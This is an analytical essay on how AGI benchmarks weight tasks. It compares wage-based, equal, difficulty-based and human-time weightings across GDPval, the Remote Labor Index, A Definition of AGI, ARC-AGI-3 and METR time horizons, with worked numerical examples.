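GDPval's dollar values are estimates from wages. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used the prices of actual projects. They collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. They also sought out unusual kinds of work that Upwork's categories miss. The professionals reported how long each project had taken and what it had cost. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200, and the most expensive projects cost over $10,000.

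An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, and it passes if a majority think that it meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the "automation rate", is the share of projects that pass. It counts a $50 project and a $10,000 project equally, but Mazeika and colleagues also added up the value of the projects each agent completed, out of a possible $143,991:

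| Agent, October 2025 | Share of projects completed | Value of completed projects | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5, but GPT-5's were worth more in total. This reversal means little because it rests on about five projects against four. The more informative result is that every agent's share of the value was less than half its share of the projects, so the projects they completed were mostly cheap ones.

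Agents have improved quickly since then. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about double Claude Opus 4.8's. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, against 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The new rate is more than sixteen times the best rate of October 2025, but if Fable 5.2 also does better on cheap projects, its share of the value is lower than 41.3%. The index also excludes work that involves dealing with a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management, so even a perfect score would not cover all remote work.

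In late 2025, the best AI result was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval's tasks are self-contained pieces of office work with full instructions, while the index's are whole projects, many of them visual or audio. People arguing that winter about whether AI could do most economically valuable work could therefore support very different answers depending on which test they cited.

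### Skills that people are paid to have ready

One objection to valuing tasks by hours and wages is that it gives too little weight to skills that employers pay for but workers rarely use. Suppose a pilot earns $200 an hour and handling an engine failure takes half an hour. Multiplying hours by wage makes handling the failure worth $100, the same as half an hour of level flight. Because engine failures are so rare, handling them would get almost no weight, even though part of the pilot's wage is for being able to do it.

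A pilot's pay includes the value of being ready for rare emergencies. Weighting tasks by hours times wages spreads that value over all the hours in the air, and so credits nearly all of it to routine flying. A system that could do only the routine part would then get credit for almost the whole job, even though no airline could replace a pilot with it.

The same thing happens at the clinic. An emergency there is valued at $90, for half an hour at $180 an hour, and emergencies carry 5% of the weight by value. Suppose the clinic also pays $60,000 to keep a doctor on call for the 100 emergencies among its 10,000 cases. Adding that to the value of the emergencies raises each one to $690 and their total weight to 30%. Assistant A's score falls from 70% to 65%, and B's rises from 85% to 88%.

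Supporters of value weighting can therefore answer part of the objection by counting on-call fees, retainers and similar payments towards the tasks they are for. This doesn't help with pilots, whose readiness has no separate price. They could answer the objection more fully by valuing whole jobs, and crediting a system with a pilot's wage only if it can do everything the airline needs a pilot for. This fits the word "autonomous" in OpenAI's definition, and the Remote Labor Index does something similar by giving no credit for half a project. But a system that fails one rare task then loses all credit for the job, so it effectively has to pass every essential task, and the prices of individual tasks no longer matter.

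### When pay and social value differ

Another objection is that pay can be a poor measure of how much good a task does. A parent earns nothing for teaching a child to read, while a tutor gets a fee. A trader can earn a great deal by reacting a moment before everyone else, even if most of the profit is another trader's loss. Pay also depends on the market in which people sell their work. GDPval's published tasks average about $42 an hour and the Remote Labor Index's projects about $22, partly because GDPval uses US wages and the index uses freelance prices. A tester who pooled the two sets and weighted them by pay would give an hour of GDPval work almost twice the weight of an hour from the index, regardless of which was more useful.

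One reply is that the economic definition is about paid work and is meant to show when AI could take over people's jobs and incomes. For that purpose, what employers pay is the right measure, even if it may be unfair. This is convincing for that purpose, but it means accepting that the definition doesn't measure generality in a broader sense, since it gives unpaid work a weight of zero, however often people use AI for it.

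A tester could instead use what economists call "shadow prices", which are estimates of what something would cost if its price reflected all its benefits and harms. These would give the parent's lessons some weight and reduce the trader's. They may well be better weights than market prices, but someone has to make the estimates, and people will disagree about them. The tester would then have to judge what matters rather than rely on the market alone.

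### Which year's prices?

Prices also change when machines take over the work. Two hundred years ago most work was farming, and machines now do nearly all of what those farmers did. Farm machinery can therefore do most economically valuable work at the prices of that time, but only a small part at today's prices, because food became cheap and people moved into other jobs. In the LessWrong thread *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, ParrotRobot (2025) raised the difficulty of pinning down OpenAI's definition. Much of that difficulty comes from not knowing which date's prices to use.

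The clinic can show how large the effect is. Assistant A passes on routine notes and common complaints, which together make up 53% of the value of the clinic's work, so A can do "most" of it. Now suppose that A is so cheap that the price of both falls by 90%. They are then worth only 10% of the total, and A's breadth drops from 53% to 10%. Its weighted score falls from 70% to 47%. A is exactly as capable as before, and it looks narrower because it succeeded. (Weights taken from usage logs have the opposite fault, since they make a system look broader when people stop asking it for things it does badly.)

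The simplest solution is to fix a date, and ask whether a system can do most of the work that people were paid for in, say, 2025, at 2025 prices. Mazeika and colleagues do something like this with a measure they call "autoflation", which works like a price index for their fixed set of projects:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method for each project) ÷ (total cost using humans)

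If a set contains only a $200 logo and an $800 floor plan, and an AI can make the logo for $5 but can't draw the plan, the cost of the set falls from $1,000 to $805, and autoflation is 19.5%. The logo still counts as $200 of work even if its market price later falls to $5. The index's prices are slightly imprecise because the projects date from different years, mostly within the previous five, and the researchers did not adjust them for inflation.

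Fixed prices also have a problem, because the list of work goes out of date. Fifty years of ordinary software, each program narrow, might eventually cover most of the work of 2025 while people moved on to jobs that no machine could do, and few would call that AGI. One could avoid this by using prices from after the economy has adjusted and asking whether AI would still be doing more than half of all valuable work. But by that standard, even a technology as important as farm machinery would barely count.

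Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to think the choice of date may matter less for AI than it did for earlier machines. Electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, but could not do the jobs those people took next. They argue that an AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have enough general skill to learn new jobs as they appeared, unless its developers had simply fitted it to the tasks in the test. If they are right, such a system would pass whichever date's prices were used. The argument is much weaker for a system that does only a little over half of the work, which is all that "most" requires, because the work it can't do may require skills that new jobs will also need.

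## Weighting every type of task equally, or requiring a pass in each

The main argument for giving every task type the same weight is that a task's frequency and pay reflect demand for it, which isn't part of what "general" means. Someone who can cook, keep accounts and calm a crying child has a wider range of abilities than someone who can keep accounts in forty formats, even if accounts are the only thing anyone pays for.

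Equal weights also don't shift with usage or prices, such as when people stop asking a chatbot for recipes or the price of a logo falls. They limit what a developer can gain from one popular skill, because in a battery of 50 task types, no single type can add more than 2 percentage points to the score. Rare tasks gain the most weight. At the clinic, emergencies make up 1% of the total when tasks are weighted by number of cases, and 25% when each type is weighted equally.

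### Ten domains at 10% each

The best-known test of this kind is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. They give each of the list's ten domains 10 points out of 100 "to prioritize breadth".

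| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
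| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

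The ten domains have equal weights, but the narrower abilities within them do not. Avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts, is worth 4 points, the same as transcribing speech. Fluency, which includes tasks such as listing uses for a pencil, is worth 6. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations and 4 out of 6 for fluency.

The domains are mental abilities, not tasks, so a rare, critical task has no weight of its own. Recognising a heart attack, for example, would draw on knowledge, reasoning and perhaps vision, and the test counts it only to the extent that skill in those domains carries over to it.

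Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and they warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, and this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting the ten results alongside the total.

But a system can score 100% only with full marks in every domain. At that score the weights don't matter, as long as none is zero, and an equally weighted average gives the same result as requiring a pass in every domain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition in this stricter way, as requiring parity with an educated adult across the whole profile, so a jagged system does not qualify. The weights still affect claims about how close a system is, such as "57% of the way to AGI".

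The published scores are now over a year old. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the published profile. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when run inside software that lets it work as an agent, but he doubted that it would reach 100% on every domain.

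A system's score depends partly on which aids testers allow. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long prompts and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. An agent that keeps good notes about its user could therefore score near zero on memory under the first approach and high under the second.

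### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues would report the percentage of adults that a system beats on each of their ten faculties, without adding up the results. The adults would be a representative sample with at least an upper secondary education, and would do the same tasks as the AI. Within a faculty, testers could pool the task scores or fit a statistical model that estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They should also report how uncertain each result is.

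Their way of reading a profile nevertheless comes close to requiring a pass in each faculty, since strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. A system below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. They conclude that a system that lags behind people on any faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence.

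Burnell and colleagues illustrated the method with imaginary systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. When they announced the framework in March 2026, they also launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### What counts as one type?

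Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, prefer not to decide which abilities make up intelligence. Like Majumdar, they define generality as a system's average performance over tasks that each have some probability of coming up. They also reject fixed lists of tasks. In their example, an engineer who assumes that robots will only play handball and badminton builds one that fails at polo.

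Dhar and colleagues also argue for testing broadly on statistical grounds, because averaging over n independent tasks cuts the error in the estimate by a factor of about √n. Part of that error comes from which tasks the tester happens to draw, and this part shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. Testing a robot only on handball, for example, can't show how well it plays polo, however many trials it gets. An earlier step in their proof includes this source of error, but their final formula depends only on the total number of questions. It therefore wrongly implies that a million questions on one task would work as well as a thousand questions on each of a thousand tasks. GPT-5's scores in the ten domains have a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. If those domains were a random sample from a longer list, its 57% score would be uncertain by about 10 points either way, however many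 questions each domain contained.

The case for many task types is therefore even stronger than their formula suggests. But their definition leaves the probabilities open. Making them equal requires a list of types, and the result depends on how the tester draws up that list. *A Definition of AGI* has three domains for memory. Merging them into one, and keeping the weights equal, raises GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65% without any change in what it can do:

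| Grouping, with equal weights | Number of types | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 27% | 57% |
| Long-term storage and retrieval merged | 9 | 28% | 61% |
| All three memory domains merged | 8 | 29% | 65% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged | 8 | 19% | 47% |
| Every narrower ability counted separately | 47 | 27% | 54% |

None of these groupings is absurd. CHC theory itself treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, as Reynolds (2025) notes in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A critic could merge the three academic domains by arguing that all three reflect what a model absorbed from text. In the last row, speed makes up 21% of the score because the test happens to divide it into ten narrow abilities.

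Researchers draw different lists of abilities from the same psychological theory, so appealing to psychology doesn't settle the grouping. One well-known version of CHC has sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC, but gives half of its generality score to a single sensory and motor domain and splits the other half among the remaining domains, so a chatbot with no body could get at most 50%. DeepMind's list has no faculty for speed and includes general knowledge within its single memory faculty. General knowledge is therefore worth a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI* but only part of a tenth in DeepMind's test.

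The theory also describes how abilities vary among people, and they may vary differently among machines. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to show what the new structure is, but a tester who grouped tasks by how models' scores correlate might have to regroup them with each generation of models.

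Testers can at least try to stop duplicate tasks from counting twice. In an example from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), an agent that leads on three tasks falls to last place when the tester adds a slightly altered copy of its worst task. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes making near-copies share weight, so that adding another copy barely changes the total. This works only if the tester can measure how similar two tasks are, which is easy for an exact copy. But deciding whether storing a memory and retrieving it are nearly the same task brings back the original question of whether to count them as one type of task or two.

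Reynolds concludes that equal weighting "isn't neutral", because it amounts to a claim that all abilities matter equally. He would give more weight to abilities that others depend on, and thinks a system that retains nothing lacks something more basic than one that is merely slow. His example weights run from 6% for speed to 14% for reasoning, based mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. But they reduce the weight of long-term storage from 10% to 7%, and GPT-5's score would rise to about 64%. GPT-5's complete failure at storage was his main reason for changing the weights, yet it would lower the score less than under equal weighting. Because high scores can offset low ones in an average, a system with no long-term memory could still score 70% even if storage carried 30% of the weight.

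### When strength can't make up for weakness

Some people conclude that averaging itself is the problem. Reynolds accepts weighted sums for an index that only describes a system, but not for a claim that fails if the system is weak in any one required area. He imagines a law firm that wants an AI to research termination clauses and reasonable notice. If the AI does well on the first and badly on the second, no average of the two scores justifies using it for both.

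The argument for treating general intelligence in this way is that abilities work together. Suppose a job needs reading, reasoning and memory, and a system succeeds at these 95%, 95% and 10% of the time. Its average is 67%, but if the failures are independent, it will finish only 9% of such jobs. *A Definition of AGI* makes a similar point by comparing a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. But the same system would finish 90% of jobs that need only reading and reasoning, so how much one weakness should lower the score depends on how many tasks need the missing ability. Burnell and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish this for their ten faculties.

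Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, offers a way to vary how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. He uses the generalized mean, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results and then undoes the power:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give low scores more influence. At p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of 1/s, and as p falls towards minus infinity only the lowest score counts. The formula can't be used at p = 0, because it would divide by zero. But when p is close to 0, sᵖ is close to 1 + p × ln s, so the calculation approaches an average of logarithms. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

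Take a system that scores 90% on one type and 10% on another. Its ordinary average is 50%, its geometric mean 30%, its harmonic mean 18% and its minimum 10%. A system that scores 50% on both gets 50% every time. Fourati's summary measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, so it rewards systems whose score holds up as the rule gets stricter. He applied it to the profiles from *A Definition of AGI*, using a total for GPT-5 that is one point higher than the 57% above:

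| Way of combining the ten domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Summary measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati takes this as evidence that averages overstate progress. He also ran the method on 17 benchmarks for four other models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that models with similar averages could differ sharply under a stricter rule.

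The size of the drop depends heavily on how the calculation treats zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for long-term storage would make the whole result 0%. To prevent this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny floor, and his 16% corresponds to a floor of 0.0001%. With a floor of 0.1% the geometric mean is about 31%, and with a floor of 1% it is about 39%. The 1% floor also raises the harmonic mean from 0% to 9% and the summary measure from 24% to about 36%.

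Nothing in the data supports choosing one millionth in particular. *A Definition of AGI* awards whole points, ten to a domain, and describes current models as scoring "near 0%" on long-term storage. The zero in the table therefore means something like "less than half a point", which could be 1% or even 4% of the domain. Raising that score from one millionth to 1% adds 23 points to Fourati's geometric mean, although the test can't detect the difference.

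He reports that his summary measure agrees better with difficult reasoning tests than the ordinary average does. GPT-5's 24% is near the 18% that its Pro version scored on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is near the 6% it scored on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support because it compares only two models, each with a different test, and a harder or easier test would have given a different percentage. The match for GPT-5 would also be much worse with a 1% floor.

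The geometric mean works better when no score is close to zero. At the clinic, switching to it from an equally weighted average lowers assistant A's score from 71% to 66% and leaves assistant B's at 88%. When a profile includes a zero, saying plainly that the system fails at long-term memory is more informative than any of the percentages.

Fourati also simulated a successor to GPT-5 that improved only in long-term storage, from 0% to 30%. This raised the ordinary average by 3 points and the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Raising reasoning from 70% to 100% would also add 3 points to the average, but less than one point to the geometric mean. One attraction of this kind of rule is that a developer who wanted a better score would work on the worst ability first. But the score could also mislead, since a crude memory that works 1% of the time would raise the geometric mean by more than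 half as much as the improvement to 30% did.

### Would a person pass?

Requiring a pass in everything would exclude almost every human. By definition, half of the people in DeepMind's sample are above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true figure is higher, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be only about one in 11. A standard for general intelligence that excludes so many people is hard to defend. Full marks on *A Definition of AGI* would be rarer still. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every dimension they test, which is a higher standard than having a college degree.

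A deaf adult with full marks in the nine other domains would score 90% on the ordinary average but 25% on the geometric mean with Fourati's floor. The lower score is plainly wrong as a description of that person's general intelligence.

A supporter can reply by lowering the bar, so that a pass in each faculty requires only doing better than the bottom 5% of adults. About 60% of people would then pass all ten if the faculties were unrelated, and more would pass if they were related. A system that can't remember yesterday's conversation would still fail. This version of the view is better because it tests for missing essential abilities without requiring excellence everywhere.

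It still requires someone to decide what is essential. Hearing probably isn't, if a system can get the same information by reading, and Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Memory is a stronger candidate, but people with severe amnesia can often reason and hold a conversation, and few would say that they lack general intelligence. A supporter could answer that such people can't do many ordinary jobs without help, and that this is what matters when judging an AI. That answer ties the list of essential types to what people need a system for. (One can also set minimums according to the harm that a failure would do, which is a separate argument.)

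Todd suspects that even a system that scored 100% in all ten domains would fall short of AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

### A hundred types at 99% each

A long list of compulsory types is also hard to pass in full, even for a system that is reliable on each one. If a system passes each of 100 types with probability 0.99, and the results are independent, it passes all of them only 37% of the time. With 1,000 types the chance is 0.004%. If testers keep adding tasks to a battery, as Morris and colleagues recommend, passing every one would become almost impossible.

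A system with a 99% chance of passing each of 100 task types has a 37% chance of passing them all, if the results are independent. Whether this counts against requiring a pass in each type depends on the source of the 1%. If it is testing error, where a system that has the skill fails because of an unlucky draw of questions, testers can reduce it by setting more questions or allowing a second attempt. The error on each type would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000 for a 95% chance of passing all 100. But if the 1% is the chance that the system lacks the skill, 37% is the chance that it has no gaps, and someone who believes that every type is essential should accept that figure. Failures also tend to occur together, because one missing ability can cause failures in several types, and this raises the chance of passing all 100 above 37%.

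One advantage of requiring a pass in each type, rather than averaging, is that counting a type twice can't change the verdict. But the verdict still depends on how finely the tester divides the types. GPT-5 scores zero in only one of the ten domains, but in 18 of the 47 narrower abilities, including rhythm, moving a mouse pointer and a card-sorting puzzle. The domain with the zero is one of three memory domains, and merging them would leave no domain at zero, since their combined score is 27%.

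Most people would still call an otherwise capable system general if it couldn't keep a beat, so a workable rule has to allow some failures. If a system has an independent 99% chance of passing each of 100 task types, allowing it to fail any two raises its chance of passing overall from 37% to 92%. But a system could then pass despite failing at medical emergencies, unless the tester has made that type compulsory.

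## Weighting tasks by difficulty or unfamiliarity

If every task type has equal weight, telling someone to leave a building that smells of gas counts as much as proving a new theorem. Some researchers would give more weight to hard tasks, or to tasks unlike anything in a system's training data. Either choice can raise the weight of rare tasks, but a task can be rare without being hard or unfamiliar.

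### Rare, difficult and unfamiliar

A task is rare if it seldom comes up, difficult if few people or systems succeed at it, and unfamiliar to a system if the system's training contained little like it. These properties often go together, but they don't have to:

| Task | Rare? | Difficult for people? | Unfamiliar to a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling someone to leave a building that smells of gas | Yes | No | No, since countless safety leaflets cover it |
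| Finding the fault in a large computer program | No | Yes | No |
| Finding a form in one clinic's own filing system | No | No | Yes |
| Working out the rules of a newly invented game | Yes | Often not | Yes |

Weighting tasks by difficulty would make the gas warning count for very little. Weighting them by unfamiliarity would too, since that advice probably appears thousands of times in a chatbot's training data.

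### What an unfamiliar task can show

One reason to give rare tasks extra weight, even when nothing depends on them, is that training data on them is often thin, so a system that succeeds probably didn't memorise the answer. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a system can reason its way through new problems or that it only repeats what it has learned. Either kind of system would pass a familiar task 95% of the time, so a pass wouldn't help the tester tell which kind it is. On an unfamiliar task, the reasoner would pass 80% of the time and the memoriser 10%. One pass would then raise the probability that the system is a reasoner from 50% to 89%, and a second, independent pass would raise it to over 98%. A failure on the first unfamiliar task would lower it to 18%.

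This weighting ignores stakes, so an invented card game is as useful a test as an unfamiliar surgical protocol. Rarity counts only as a sign that training data is scarce, and the sign is rough because a disease that doctors hardly ever see may still be in every medical textbook.

Unfamiliar tasks are valuable as evidence of generality, but that doesn't make them a large part of it. A tester can learn a lot about a system from an unfamiliar card game and still give card games almost no weight when estimating how much work the system could do.

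### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

In a 2019 paper quoted by ARC Prize, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise to the new tasks. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill from the same starting point, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. As with other measures of adaptation, someone still has to choose the tasks.

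Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles rely only on knowledge that people have from birth or early childhood. They avoid language, because a system with more English in its training would have an advantage. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. When it launched in March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

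The scores have risen very quickly since then. The May figures below come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the GPT-5.6 Sol figure from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Developer's own set-up |
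|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

Between moves, the standard set-up keeps only the notes a model writes, while the developer's set-up also keeps the model's reasoning. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare developers on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But people remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the developer's set-up seems the fairer comparison with them.

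ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public and counted their moves. In the developer's set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. By this measure it learns the games more efficiently than people do. But Chollet's definition also accounts for earlier experience, and move counts don't reveal how many similar games were in a model's training data. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

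### Plotting success against difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, uses difficulty differently. In *I.G* (2018), he starts from the fact that no system with limited resources can succeed at every task, so generality can't require that. He compares two systems that both average 80% over five tasks. One scores between 75 and 85% on each, and the other scores 100% on four and zero on the fifth. The first looks more general, but similar scores across tasks are a good sign only if the tasks are equally hard, since any normal system does better on easy ones.

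He therefore calls a system general if it passes nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even if it fails beyond that. Write ψ(h) for the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system passes. Its capability C is the area under this curve, and two more formulas give its generality:

m = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2m − C²), and generality = 1 ÷ spread

If the system passes everything up to difficulty C and nothing beyond it, m equals C²/2 and the spread is zero. The spread grows as the system fails easier tasks and passes harder ones. Take two invented systems and a battery with difficulties from 0 to 10:

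| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | Half at every difficulty | All up to 5, none above |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Capability C | 5 | 5 |
| m | 25 | 12.5 |
| Spread | 5 | 0 |
| Generality | 0.2 | Infinite |

Two AI systems can have the same average score even if one completes the easier half of tasks and the other completes a random half. Their users would notice the difference immediately. Someone who knows how hard a task is can predict whether the first system will manage it, while the second has only a 50% chance of completing even the simplest request.

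This approach gives rare, easy tasks some importance without using any measure of harm. If Y started failing a tenth of the tasks with difficulty between 0 and 1, its spread would rise from 0 to 0.94. Failing a tenth of those between 4 and 5 would raise it only to 0.3. So because recognising a gas leak is so easy, failing to do it reduces a system's generality more than failing at a task near the limit of its ability.

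Generality in this sense doesn't measure how capable a system is. A system that passes all of the simplest tasks and no others also has infinite generality, so a tester has to report both generality and capability. The results also depend on the difficulty scale. Suppose the tester stretches the upper half of the scale from 5–10 to 5–20. X's capability doubles to 10 and Y's stays at 5, although both pass the same tasks as before. The tester must still decide how much each task counts among tasks of equal difficulty, which brings back the problem of how to divide tasks into types.

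### Letting the results set the weights

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of those who take them from the same table of results. In a common version,

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = slope × (ability − difficulty)

where p is the chance of success. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The slope describes how sharply a task separates stronger systems from weaker ones.

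In the simplest form, the Rasch model, every task has the same slope. If all systems take the same tasks, the estimate of a system's ability depends only on how many it passes, so a hard task counts no more than an easy one. When slopes differ, the estimate depends on the sum of the slopes of the tasks it passed, so each task's slope acts as its weight. A task with a slope of 2 counts as much as four tasks with a slope of 0.5.

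Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe it as a major measure of AI progress but say its units are harder to interpret than hours of human work.

Weighting by slope is a sensible way to rank AI systems, because tasks that every system passes don't help to order them, and the weights come from data rather than opinion. But a task gets a steep slope only when success on it goes along with success on the rest of the battery, so a task that needs an unusual skill gets a shallow one. If strong and weak systems are equally likely to miss a gas leak, for example, the slope for gas leaks is zero and the task gets no weight. The method therefore tends to give little weight to the isolated gaps that someone judging generality would want to find.

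### Difficulty measured in human hours

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. AI agents then try each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

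ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a − b × log₂(time a person needs)

The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. Imagine a system whose odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. If its odds are even at four hours, they are two to one at two hours and four to one, or 80%, at one hour. Its 50% horizon is therefore four hours and its 80% horizon one hour. (Its 99% horizon would be under three minutes.)

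GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had become almost too easy for the model. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the test's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for five of those.

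*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

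The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore good evidence that AI is improving fast, but weaker evidence that a given model can do a full day's work.

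A time horizon also doesn't measure generality, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Even within these fields, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. Its 50% success rate on these tasks came more from large differences between tasks of similar length than from luck on each attempt.

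Everyday work may be harder still. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizons for real work are 33 times shorter inside OpenAI, and 41 times shorter inside Google, than benchmarks imply. The exact ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch index scores. But METR gives a plausible reason for such a gap. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs have neither.

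### Hard for whom?

METR's method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but that isn't always true. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, scored poorly on games that ordinary people can solve.

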